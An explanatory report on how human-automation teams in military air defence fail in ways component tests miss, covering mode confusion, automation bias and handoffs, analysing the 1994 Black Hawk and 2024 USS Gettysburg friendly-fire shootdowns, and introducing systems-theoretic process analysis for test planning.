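# Failures of human-automation teams that component tests miss, and how to test for them in military AI

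## What team-level failures are and why tests of the parts miss them

A human-automation team is a group of people and machines that share a task, such as a radar crew and the software that sorts contacts for it. A team-level failure is a bad outcome that comes from how the operators and the automation interact, and it can happen even when every part meets its specification. Engineers and psychologists have studied such failures since at least the early 1980s, mostly in process plants and airliner cockpits. The subject now matters to armed forces because they are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into target recognition, air defence and uncrewed vehicles. Much of their testing consists of component tests, which check the algorithm, the device or the operator alone against its own specification, and a team can fail even if all its parts pass.

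In an invented example, an air-defence post uses software that labels radar tracks as friendly, hostile or unknown. The specification requires correct labels on 95 percent of recorded tracks and tolerates the remaining errors because a person will confirm each label before anyone fires. The software scores 96 percent. The operators are tested on a simulator, where an instructor has confirmed every label in advance, and they make the right decision each time. On a busy night, the software starts to post labels before anyone has confirmed them, as its designers intended for heavy traffic, and marks them with a thin outline instead of a thick one. An operator mistakes an unconfirmed hostile label for a confirmed one and fires on a returning friendly drone. The software was within its permitted error rate, and the operator followed the procedure she had learned. But the software's designers had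 assumed that a person would check the label, the people who wrote the firing procedure had assumed that someone already had, and no test checked whether the two assumptions were compatible.

### The team as the unit of analysis

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded cognitive systems engineering, a field that studies people and machines by what they do together. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, first published in 1983), they objected to taking a man-machine system apart as if it were a mechanism. Operators work with a mental model of the machine, and the machine's design contains an image of the operator, made up of the designer's assumptions about what the user knows and will do. If the model or the image is wrong, the team can fail even though the operator and the machine each work properly. Designers therefore have to match the machine's image to how real users think, as well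 as to their reach and eyesight. In the air-defence case, the software was designed for an operator who would confirm its labels, but the real operator received them as already confirmed.

They proposed treating people and machines as one unit, a joint cognitive system, which perceives, decides and acts, and judging it by what it does. Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a 2011 handbook entry, gives the simplest cases. A person alone is a cognitive system, while a person using an artefact is a joint one, as are two people working together. The system's boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis. The operator and the console are enough for testing whether a display is legible. Testing whether the post will fire on friendly forces also has to include the colleague who confirms labels and probably the unit that flies the drone, because a test of the console alone would miss the failure.

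The habit Hollnagel and Woods attacked is old. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, trace the view of people as parts of a work system back to Newtonian mechanics and La Mettrie's 1747 treatise *Man a Machine*, and find it still widespread in their own discipline. Safety engineering has a similar view. According to Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, common accident models assume that component failures cause accidents, and that reliable components therefore prevent them. She writes that this was true of fairly simple electromechanical systems but is no longer true of complex systems that include software and organisations.

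*State of science*, a review of research on human error, goes further and treats any system that includes people as indivisible, so that only the whole can be studied. A briefing by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Pentagon, similarly says that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. The briefing, *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), offers this as a principle, with references but no measurements of its own, and recommends measuring the human and the machine as well as the team. For planning tests, it is enough to claim that component results leave out some of the information that determines whether the team fails, and this weaker claim is easier to defend.

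### The kinds of failure

An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. For example, a surveillance drone turns for home mid-task because its fuel estimate has crossed a preset limit. Its operator, who never knew about the limit, spends the next minute looking for a fault.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from airline flying. They found that the risk of automation surprises was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding command, the crew had gaps in its understanding of the automation, and the automation gave weak feedback about what it was doing. Crews mostly noticed the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when the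 aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then they might have little time to recover.

In *mode confusion*, the operator acts as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a button on a weapon console might mark a track for observation in one mode and assign it to a launcher in another. An operator who mistakes the second mode for the first could assign a missile to an aircraft they meant only to observe.

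*Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity* is slow or wrong intervention by an operator who has lost track of the situation while monitoring automation. For example, a soldier has watched a convoy drive itself for two hours when the lead truck stops at a washed-out bridge and returns control to her. She reverses before she has worked out where the other trucks are. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* attributes this problem to lost skill and lost awareness of the situation. It traces the loss of awareness to lapses of vigilance, complacency, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and changes in the feedback operators receive.

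A *handoff* is the transfer of control authority, or of the knowledge needed to use it, from one person or machine to another. Control authority is the right and the technical ability to command a given function at a given moment. A handoff can fail to transfer either the authority or the knowledge. For example, the crew at one ground station might pass an armed drone to a crew at another at the end of a shift without mentioning that a friendly patrol has entered the search area. The new crew would have full control of the drone but would not know that it had a reason to hold fire.

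*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Crews were sometimes unsure who or what had authority over which function, did not notice changes in the automation's configuration, or got control back late and abruptly. Because these cases were selected for having gone wrong, they can't be used to estimate how common such breakdowns are, but they do show that the breakdowns occur with trained crews in certified aircraft.

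The remaining two failures concern cues, which are marks, sounds or messages that an aid uses to point the operator to a possible target. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong cue or recommendation. For example, an aid draws a box round a tractor and labels it an armoured vehicle, and the analyst forwards it as a target instead of zooming in to check. An *omission error* is failing to notice or act on something because the automation did not flag it. For example, the aid draws no box round a launcher under netting, and the analyst moves on to the next image although the launcher's outline is plain to see.

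Both stem from automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, users act on the system's cues, or on the absence of cues, without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Both forms produce the same wrong answer on a score sheet, so a trial has to record whether the operator looked at the contrary evidence.

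### Why component tests do not sample the failures

A component test fixes the inputs to one part of the team. Engineers feed the software recorded tracks, and an instructor shows the operator scripted displays. In service, each one's inputs depend on the other. The display depends on what the software has just done, the software's state depends on what the operator last entered or failed to enter, and the operator's response depends on what she believes about that state. The combinations of display, software state and belief that lead to failure arise from this exchange, which neither test includes.

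Suppose a system has five modes. The mode it is in and the mode the operator believes it is in can pair up in twenty-five ways, and the operator is right in five of them. An operator test in which the instructor announces the mode covers only those five. A software test covers all five modes but doesn't check what the operator believes. Mode confusion happens in the other twenty pairings, and neither test would reach any of them even with ten times as many runs.

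The arithmetic of error rates has the same hole in it. Suppose the software mislabels 5 percent of tracks, and operators in their own test miss 10 percent of the wrong labels that an instructor has planted. It is natural to multiply the two and expect an uncaught error on 0.5 percent of tracks. But the correct formula is

P(uncaught error) = P(software wrong) × P(operator misses it, given that the software is wrong in service),

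and the operator test did not measure the last term. If months of mostly correct labels have made the operators less watchful, so that they now miss 60 percent of the wrong ones, uncaught errors rise to 3 percent of tracks. That is six times the forecast, with the same software and the same people. The difference could also run the other way, if operators in service know things about the area that no script gave them.

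The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a deep-learning system that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as human specialists under controlled conditions. But it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only in the field. Military failures of this kind have had worse consequences, as when American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in 1994.

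Such disasters are rare, but Woods and Sarter explain why their rarity is little reassurance. They saw coordination problems directly in full-mission simulations. The same problems occurred occasionally in ordinary operations, usually without consequence, because experienced crews compensated for awkward automation with workarounds and private rules about when to switch it off. Accidents happened only when other problems, such as fatigue or an unusual flight situation, were also present. A clean safety record may therefore reflect the current operators' skill more than the soundness of the design.

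### How automation changes the operator's task

The last term of the formula differs between test and service largely because the operator's work differs. The classic account is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about process plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation changes the human task instead of removing it. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

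Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use and a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant, but an operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Takeovers also demand more skill than normal running because they come when something is already wrong. Monitoring is just as hard. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Woods and Sarter describe how an autopilot may quietly counter the effects of icing on one wing until it nears its limits, so that the crew has to take over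 an aircraft already in trouble.

Bainbridge based her argument on a modest set of studies and on plant experience, and experimenters have since tested monitoring and mode awareness directly. Her argument implies that testing an operator who is fresh, alert and expecting faults measures a different task from the one that operator will have after six months of quiet watches. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would lack. Similarly, if recruits are going to run a system, a trial crewed by veterans could overstate how well it will perform.

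### Would better specifications catch them?

Many designers do not accept that team-level failures are a separate class. Woods and Sarter collected designers' replies to evidence of coordination breakdowns: the system "performed as designed", the pilots behaved erratically, or some people have trouble with modern technology. On this view, a team-level failure is either an ordinary operator error, which training can fix, or the result of an incomplete specification, which a better requirement on one component would have caught.

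The designers have a point about specifications. A rule that unconfirmed labels must look unmistakably different from confirmed ones might have saved the drone in the invented case, and engineers could check much of it without an operator. Critics of component thinking write such rules themselves. *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023) offers ten requirements for machines that work jointly with people, a list it describes as partial and preliminary. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) sets out what an autopilot's interface should convey, including its current targets, whether it is approaching an operating limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. A contract could also include Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. When engineers can foresee an interaction and write a rule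 for it, they have one fewer to look for in an expensive trial.

But a component can meet such a requirement without achieving the requirement's purpose. Woods and Sarter distinguish the presence of data from *observability*, the work a person must do to get meaning from the data. Airliners showed the current autopilot mode on the primary flight display, but pilots still lost track of mode changes. An inspection can confirm that the thin outline appears on the screen, but whether a tired operator with thirty tracks notices it depends on both the operator and the screen. Designers can't solve this by adding an alarm for each case they discover, because the alarms compete for the same attention and create a new interaction problem.

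Whoever writes a requirement must also have anticipated the interaction, and machine learning makes this harder. The National Academies committee observed that most work on military requirements assumes that software performs the same way every time, whereas learned models can fail on data that differs only slightly from their training data, and people may then have to take on unplanned work.

The label "operator error" is often accurate but explains little. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people in many industries blame erratic individuals for undermining systems that otherwise worked as designed. Woods and Sarter argue that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that gives the same input different meanings in different modes. In their account, several contributors are each necessary and only jointly sufficient, so they do not want to shift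 the blame to the designer. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) provides some field evidence for their view. It compared two explanations of surprises in aviation. The first was based on individual cognition measured against a norm. In the second, people make sense of events through a process spread across crew and equipment, and the survey data fitted this explanation well. That supports studying the crew and equipment together, but nobody seems to have a good figure for how many failures a better specification would have prevented.

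### Kinds of testing and degrees of human involvement

Armed forces test new systems in two broad ways, under official rules that differ between countries. Developmental testing is done during design to find and fix faults. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of real units in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for use. Component tests belong mainly to developmental testing. Operational testing brings people and machine together, but by then the interface and the training course are expensive to change. A human-in-the-loop trial, a live or simulated test in which real operators use the system on realistic tasks, can happen at either stage, and an early one on a simulator leaves time for repairs.

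A field test of the whole team is not enough if testers record only whether the mission succeeded, because the operator may have made up for a poor machine, or the machine for a poor operator. Wojton and colleagues, writing for the Pentagon's operational test office, therefore want testers to measure how the members coordinate during the mission, as well as what the team can do and what it achieves. In 2021 they wrote that evaluators did not yet analyse interaction. They also held that existing methods work well when the machine is only a tool, meaning that it follows direct instructions and does not share a goal with its user. Evidence from cockpits gives reason to doubt this, since most people would call the autopilots of the 1990s tools, and crews regularly lost track of which mode they were in.

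The failures a trial must look for depend on the operator's role at the moment of action. The operator may have to approve each action, which is often called being "in the loop". A National Academies publication calls this management by consent, in which the system makes a decision and notifies the operator for approval. Commission errors are the main danger here because approval can become a reflex, and Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control the system. If the operator is instead "on the loop", supervising the system and able to stop it, omission errors and out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity matter more. The tester then has to compare the time an operator needs to notice, understand and intervene with the time the weapon allows. If the operator does not respond, a system that needs consent will not act, but one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead.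 Mode confusion is therefore especially dangerous in a system that can switch between the two arrangements.

The human may also be absent. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, uses "off-the-loop" for weapons that can select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time, and argues that forces may permissibly use them. People are still part of the joint cognitive system, because someone chose the search area, loaded the target descriptions and judged that no friendly troops would be there. The handoff happens before launch, and afterwards there may be no one able to correct it, so a trial of such a weapon has to include the planners and the information they had.

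## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown and the 2024 USS Gettysburg shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the crew of an American radar aircraft had spoken to both the helicopters and the fighters that morning. The crews relied on automatic identification equipment and a radar picture maintained by a computer, though none of the aircraft carried AI. Several teams investigated the shootdown, so we can check in unusual detail which parts worked.

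### Who was responsible for what

The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which a coalition protected Iraqi Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Each day, fighters were supposed to search the zone by radar before any other coalition aircraft entered it. The Army helicopters flew people and supplies to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq, and were officially exempt from waiting for the search. Leveson, Allen and Storey write in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption.

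An Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft, a converted Boeing 707 with a radar dome, directed the traffic from Turkish airspace. Its en route controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and its zone controller handled aircraft inside it. A senior director supervised both, while a surveillance section tracked and identified unknown aircraft. The aircraft also carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the air commander and could stop an engagement. The AWACS crew had never worked together before that day.

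### The morning of 14 April

Leveson reproduces the official timeline, which puts the shootdown at 0730. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* gives 10:30, so the official timeline evidently uses universal time, three hours behind local time. In local time, the helicopter crews called the AWACS at the Iraqi border at about 9:21, and the en route controller labelled their track. They landed at Zakhu, then called again at 9:54 to report that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The controller resumed tracking the helicopters but did not know which town Lima was and did not look it up.

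At about 10:11, the helicopters flew into mountains, and their signals faded from the AWACS screens. The computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and direction, but the letter H, which marked it as a helicopter, disappeared. The surveillance officer then placed an arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position, and a light blinked on the director's console. The director did not respond. After sixty seconds, the system automatically removed the arrow and the light.

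At 10:15, the lead F-15 pilot checked in with the Airborne Command Element, who told him nothing relevant had changed since his briefing. The fighters entered the zone at 10:20. A minute later, the en route controller deleted the helicopters' symbol, the last visual reminder that they were there. The senior director later testified that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. He added that the crew did not want to send a false position to commanders on the ground, who received the same picture.

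At 10:22, the lead pilot reported a low, slow contact about 40 nautical miles away. The zone controller answered "clean there", meaning his screen showed nothing. Over the next four minutes, the helicopters' friendly identification signals reappeared on the AWACS screens, first intermittently and then continuously. When the pilot reported the contact again at about 20 miles, a controller answered "hits there" but did not say that the contact might be friendly. In the final two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

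At 10:28, the lead pilot saw a helicopter and flew past to identify it. He reported two Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two". The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, and each pilot fired one missile, about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

### Radios, codes, schedules and the visual pass

The helicopters had stayed on the en route radio frequency while the fighters had switched to the one for the zone, so the helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them as targets. Even on the same frequency, the helicopter crews and fighter pilots could not have talked in the F-15s' normal radio mode, HAVE QUICK II, which hops between frequencies to defeat jamming. One helicopter had an older, incompatible version. The other had the right radio, but the air command had refused the Army helicopters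 the cryptographic support they needed to synchronise with the fighters' radios.

The F-15s could also transmit without frequency hopping, and their orders required this when certain types of aircraft were in the zone, but the Black Hawk was not one of them. The operation's commander testified that he had been briefed that the helicopters used the en route frequency as a safety measure because they lacked the new radios. But this could protect the helicopters only if the fighters' procedures accounted for it.

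In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an interrogator in one aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder in the other replies automatically. Mode I was a general code, set to 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. Mode II identified the individual aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted and gave the most reliable identification. The helicopters were still sending 42 inside the zone. In GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, other Black Hawk pilots said that they routinely kept the outside code in the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

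The president of the Air Force's accident board said the Mode I reply was missing because the Black Hawks were using the wrong code. But an Air Force task force later found that the F-15s should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, regardless of its code, with the settings the pilots described for some of their attempts. The AWACS was receiving such replies at the time. The evidence on Mode IV is also unclear. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first Mode IV check had been positive. Nine days later, he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and that he had attributed it to an equipment anomaly.

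The daily flight order should have warned the pilots, but it listed the helicopters "as required" instead of giving times, because Army missions changed at short notice. The Army's weekly schedules lacked detail, its daily updates came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air staff. After its mission changed in 1991, the operation had abolished the post that linked the Army and air staffs.

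One F-16 squadron had the helicopters' flight information because its leader had made a special effort to get it for his pilots, who sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron's leader had not, because his pilots stayed at high altitude. The operation's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter flights in their paperwork and assumed every squadron received the same information.

Inside the AWACS, the en route controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to the zone controller at the border. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, which usually stayed near the border and soon left again, so the zone controller did not know helicopters were in his area, and the en route controller thought they were still near the border. The surveillance section also believed it was responsible for unknown tracks only south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers thought it was responsible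 for them across the whole area, a view that Air Force regulations supported.

The visual pass was the last safeguard. The lead pilot told GAO that he had looked for three to four seconds, and the wingman for two to three seconds from farther away. Each helicopter carried six American flags, but the accident board concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen any markings at their speed, height and distance. The helicopters had extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look like Hinds carrying weapons. The pilots had trained on photographs, taken from the ground, of Black Hawks without the tanks.

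The wingman later said that "Tally two" meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Hinds, so he believed both pilots had independently identified the helicopters when only he had.

### Two explanations

Leveson and colleagues explain the accident as a failure of control. In their model, an organisation is a hierarchy of controllers, each of which directs the level below and depends on feedback from it. Each level must enforce certain safety constraints, such as the requirement that pilots know which aircraft are in the zone. When a constraint is broken, the analyst looks for the missing or wrong command and then for its cause, which might be a false picture of the situation, poor feedback, a delay or an unclear division of duties between controllers. Analysts can use a related method, systems-theoretic process analysis, to look for such flaws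 in control before an accident.

The fighter pilots believed no friendly helicopters were in the zone because almost everyone had told them so. The AWACS crew had trained together in one simulator session instead of the required two, and some members missed it. The session used outdated maps and did not list Black Hawks as friendly participants. Two experienced staff were aboard to explain how things were done in practice, but one was on break in the galley and the other was napping.

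The Army helicopters and Air Force fighters had separate chains of command that met only at the operation's commander. He had asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but the Air Force said it could not spare one. The rules of engagement were meant to slow pilots down so that their superiors could intervene, but these pilots acted faster than anyone above them could respond. Leveson and colleagues conclude that commanders had no formal way to learn how actual practice had changed.

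In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explains the accident mainly by that change. He analyses the accident at the level of individuals, groups and organisations, and connects these levels through what he calls *practical drift*, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

The missing handover at the border is a clear example of drift. It saved the controllers work and did no harm while the helicopters stayed near Zakhu. The pilots' failure to consult the Airborne Command Element may be another example. The orders required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft, but the accident board believed such reports might no longer have been common practice. Drift becomes dangerous when one group departs from a rule that another still relies on. The F-15 pilots relied on the rule that nobody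 entered the zone before them, and the Airborne Command Element expected pilots to ask before firing. The operation had gone more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flight hours without a major accident, so nobody had much reason to check these assumptions.

In both explanations, drift is a normal result of people finding easier ways to work. Snook pays more attention to the pilots' state of mind. Leveson and colleagues report his argument that the pilots had a rare chance of combat, had learned to react fast and heard what they expected to hear on the radio. Snook traces the skipped handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers, but Leveson and colleagues reply that crews skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side.

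If Snook is right, a trial in which every terminal worked might have missed the problem, whereas if Leveson and colleagues are right, any trial that sent a helicopter deep into the zone could have found it. A single accident can't settle which account is right, and this one involved so many mistakes (an Air Combat Command official counted more than 130) that it offers examples for almost any theory.

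### Did it happen without failed components?

Leveson writes that all the physical components worked exactly as intended, "except perhaps for the IFF system". This is a large exception, because tests after the shootdown did not establish that the whole IFF system had worked. The lead pilot's interrogator worked in the tests, but the wingman's could not display the Mode IV signals from the test set. Laboratory staff took both interrogators apart and found no fault that would have affected performance. Weapons impact and fire had destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other helicopter's transponder had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working.

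The accident board offered several possible reasons for the missing Mode IV reply, and a component test could have covered only some of them. The interrogators might have misread the signals, or crews might have loaded the wrong codes, although the Army objected that there was no evidence for this. The pilots might have selected the wrong mode. The two transponders, replying close together, might have garbled each other's signals, which could happen even if both met their specifications. The mountains might also have blocked the signals.

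The broken terminal Snook describes is another exception to the claim that no component failed. A more accurate claim is that no known component failure explains the shootdown. Even a proven IFF fault would not be enough to explain it. IFF can only confirm friends, so an aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily an enemy. The schedule, the AWACS and the visual pass existed to cover such cases.

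Individuals also made serious errors. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and his wingman, who could not identify them, did not tell him so. Neither made a second pass or reported to the Airborne Command Element. The AWACS controllers never told the fighter pilots about the helicopters. The head of the AWACS mission crew had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified, which a check of the crew's records would have shown.

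Official bodies gave these errors different weight. The accident board president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, begins with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters and ends with the misidentification. The later Air Force task force named only two causes: the AWACS crew's failure to provide an accurate picture and the pilots' mistake. The task force mainly asked whether the shootdown pointed to a wider problem in the Air Force, and its narrow account of the causes fits its conclusion that it did not.

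Military law also directs attention to individuals. The accident board had to collect evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and prosecutors could charge individual officers, but no charge could address the gaps between their units. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against negligent homicide charges because he considered the pilots' misidentification an independent, intervening act. Only the senior director faced a court-martial, which acquitted him.

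The pilots' conduct also deserved scrutiny. GAO criticised the board for leaving out the pilots' duty to contact the Airborne Command Element. A week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an intercept. Officials described an intense rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots, and two F-16 pilots were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they left the zone.

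The first fixes dealt mostly with the connections between units. Commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation that Mode IV was working before any aircraft entered the zone.

### USS Gettysburg

In the second case, several components did fail. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The ship commanded air defence for the group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was under attack by Houthi drones and missiles. The cruiser's crew had misidentified returning jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

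TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who found repeated faults in the ship's IFF system. It sometimes showed outdated signals, or failed to match its signals with data from the network that ships and aircraft use to share sensor tracks. Link 16, the data link that exchanges positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks. According to Air Force Times, it was down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems.

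Engineers could have found many of these faults without a full crew. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected the whole fleet and involved how systems worked together, so tests would have had to connect the systems to find it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' automated combat system.

The team-level failure was that the people on watch did not know the IFF was broken. TWZ reports that information about the faults had not been properly passed up the chain of command. A missing reply suggests that an approaching aircraft is not a friend if the crew believes the IFF works, whereas a crew that knows it is down can learn nothing from the missing reply. Repairing the IFF would probably have saved the jet, but a crew that can't tell when its equipment has failed will be just as vulnerable to the next fault.

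Other misunderstandings made the jets look more suspicious. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing that did not reach every unit. Commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew tagged the two returning jets as "unknown". After the cruiser launched its first missile, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

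The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training and cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. This short summary omits the equipment faults that figure prominently in the investigation. The investigators also concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. As in 1994, information existed that could have prevented the shootdown, but it did not reach the decision-maker in a form that changed the decision to fire. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, so it is hard to judge how much weight the investigators gave each cause.

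The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 may belong with these cases, depending on what an official inquiry finds caused it.

### What tests could have shown

The table lists the most important interactions. "Partly" means that a component test could have revealed a contributing weakness but not how it misled the team.

| Interaction | Could a component test have shown it? | What a trial would have had to include |
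|---|---|---|
| **1994:** Helicopters and fighters could not talk to each other | Partly. The radio specifications showed the mismatch, but not the omission from the fighters' orders | Both types of aircraft in the zone, using their real orders and radio settings |
| **1994:** Fighters received no steady IFF reply | Partly. A bench test could find a faulty set, but not garbling or blocked signals | Fighters interrogating two helicopters flying close together in mountains, with the codes their crews normally used |
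| **1994:** Fighter pilots did not expect friendly helicopters | No | The real planning process, with a late change to a helicopter flight and a check of what each squadron received |
| **1994:** Controllers did not hand over the helicopters | No | A new AWACS crew and a helicopter flight deep into the zone, with no prompt from the testers |
| **1994:** The arrow expired before the senior director responded | Partly. A software test would confirm the sixty-second limit, but not whether a busy director would notice the arrow | A fading friendly track during heavy traffic, followed by questions about where the helicopters were |
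| **1994:** The lead pilot took "Tally two" as confirmation | Partly. A recognition test could show that pilots confused the two types of helicopter | Fast passes by pairs of pilots over friendly helicopters with fuel tanks fitted, with their radio calls recorded |
| **1994:** Pilots fired before the Airborne Command Element intervened | No | An unidentified aircraft and a realistic incentive to act quickly, with the time to each report and order recorded |
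| **2024:** The watch team did not know that the IFF had failed | Partly. Tests could find the fault, but not who knew about it | An IFF fault hours before an attack, a normal change of watch, and questions to the new team about what was working |
| **2024:** The cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed | No | Reassigned jets returning during a missile attack, soon after a data-link outage, with a ship that had rarely worked with the group |
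| **2024:** Warnings did not produce a prompt order to cease fire | No | A friendly-fire warning on a crowded voice circuit, with the time to a cease-fire order recorded |

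## Finding unsafe interactions before the trial with systems-theoretic process analysis

A trial that would have exposed the dangers behind the 1994 shootdown is easy to design now, because investigators have explained where the helicopters were and who did not know it. Testers of a new system have to choose a few dozen situations to put in front of a crew, out of a very large number, without an accident report to guide them.

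In an invented example, a two-person fighter crew directs two uncrewed aircraft, Kite 1 and Kite 2, and a ground station can also command them. Each Kite is always in one of four states: under the fighter's control, under the ground station's control, flying a task by itself or returning home. The fighter crew and the ground crew each believe the Kite is in one of those states. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations for one Kite and 64 × 64 = 4,096 for both. Both crews are right about both aircraft in only 16 of them. Lost radio links, weather and enemy action multiply the total. Since crews are right most of the time, sixty ordinary sorties would mostly revisit those 16 harmless combinations.

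Testers therefore first need a hazard analysis, which is a structured search on paper for situations that could lead to harm. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one such method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback among controllers, whether people or machines. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the same model of control she used to explain the Black Hawk case.

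### Starting from commands instead of broken parts

In an older method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. For a radio, the failures might include "transmits nothing" and "transmits continuously". The method suits faults like those in the USS Gettysburg's identification equipment. It is less suited to cases where the team fails even though every part works as intended, because the analysis starts from a failed part.

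John Thomas of MIT illustrates the difference with the crash of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina in September 2008. A tyre burst during take-off and damaged sensors on the landing gear. The pilots tried to stop and called for reverse thrust. Because of the damaged sensors, the computer registered the aircraft as airborne, ignored the command and increased thrust instead. A part did break, so a very thorough failure analysis could have traced the effects of the burst tyre through to the increase in thrust. But at the dangerous step, the control system responded to false information as its designers intended, and engineers looking for broken parts have little reason to examine a system that is working as designed.

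Leveson and Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that analysts who compared STPA with failure modes analysis and fault trees found the same scenarios with STPA, plus many that involved no failure. Leveson invented the method, so comparisons by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

The work can be divided between the two methods. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, McCafferty and Bumgardner describe using STPA on a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. Both were from the US Air Force and were working at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They left out component failures because other engineers had already analysed them.

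### The four steps

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends STPA for planning tests and, following the handbook, divides it into four steps.

Analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent. For the Kites, these could include the death of friendly troops, the loss of an aircraft and a failed mission. They then name the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that a Kite is free to fire while friendly forces are inside its attack area. Another is that a Kite cannot fire when friendly forces depend on it for protection. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy, such as that no Kite may be free to fire while friendly forces are inside its attack area. McCafferty and Bumgardner liked starting with losses because it stopped the team from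 using the analysis to justify a test plan it had already written.

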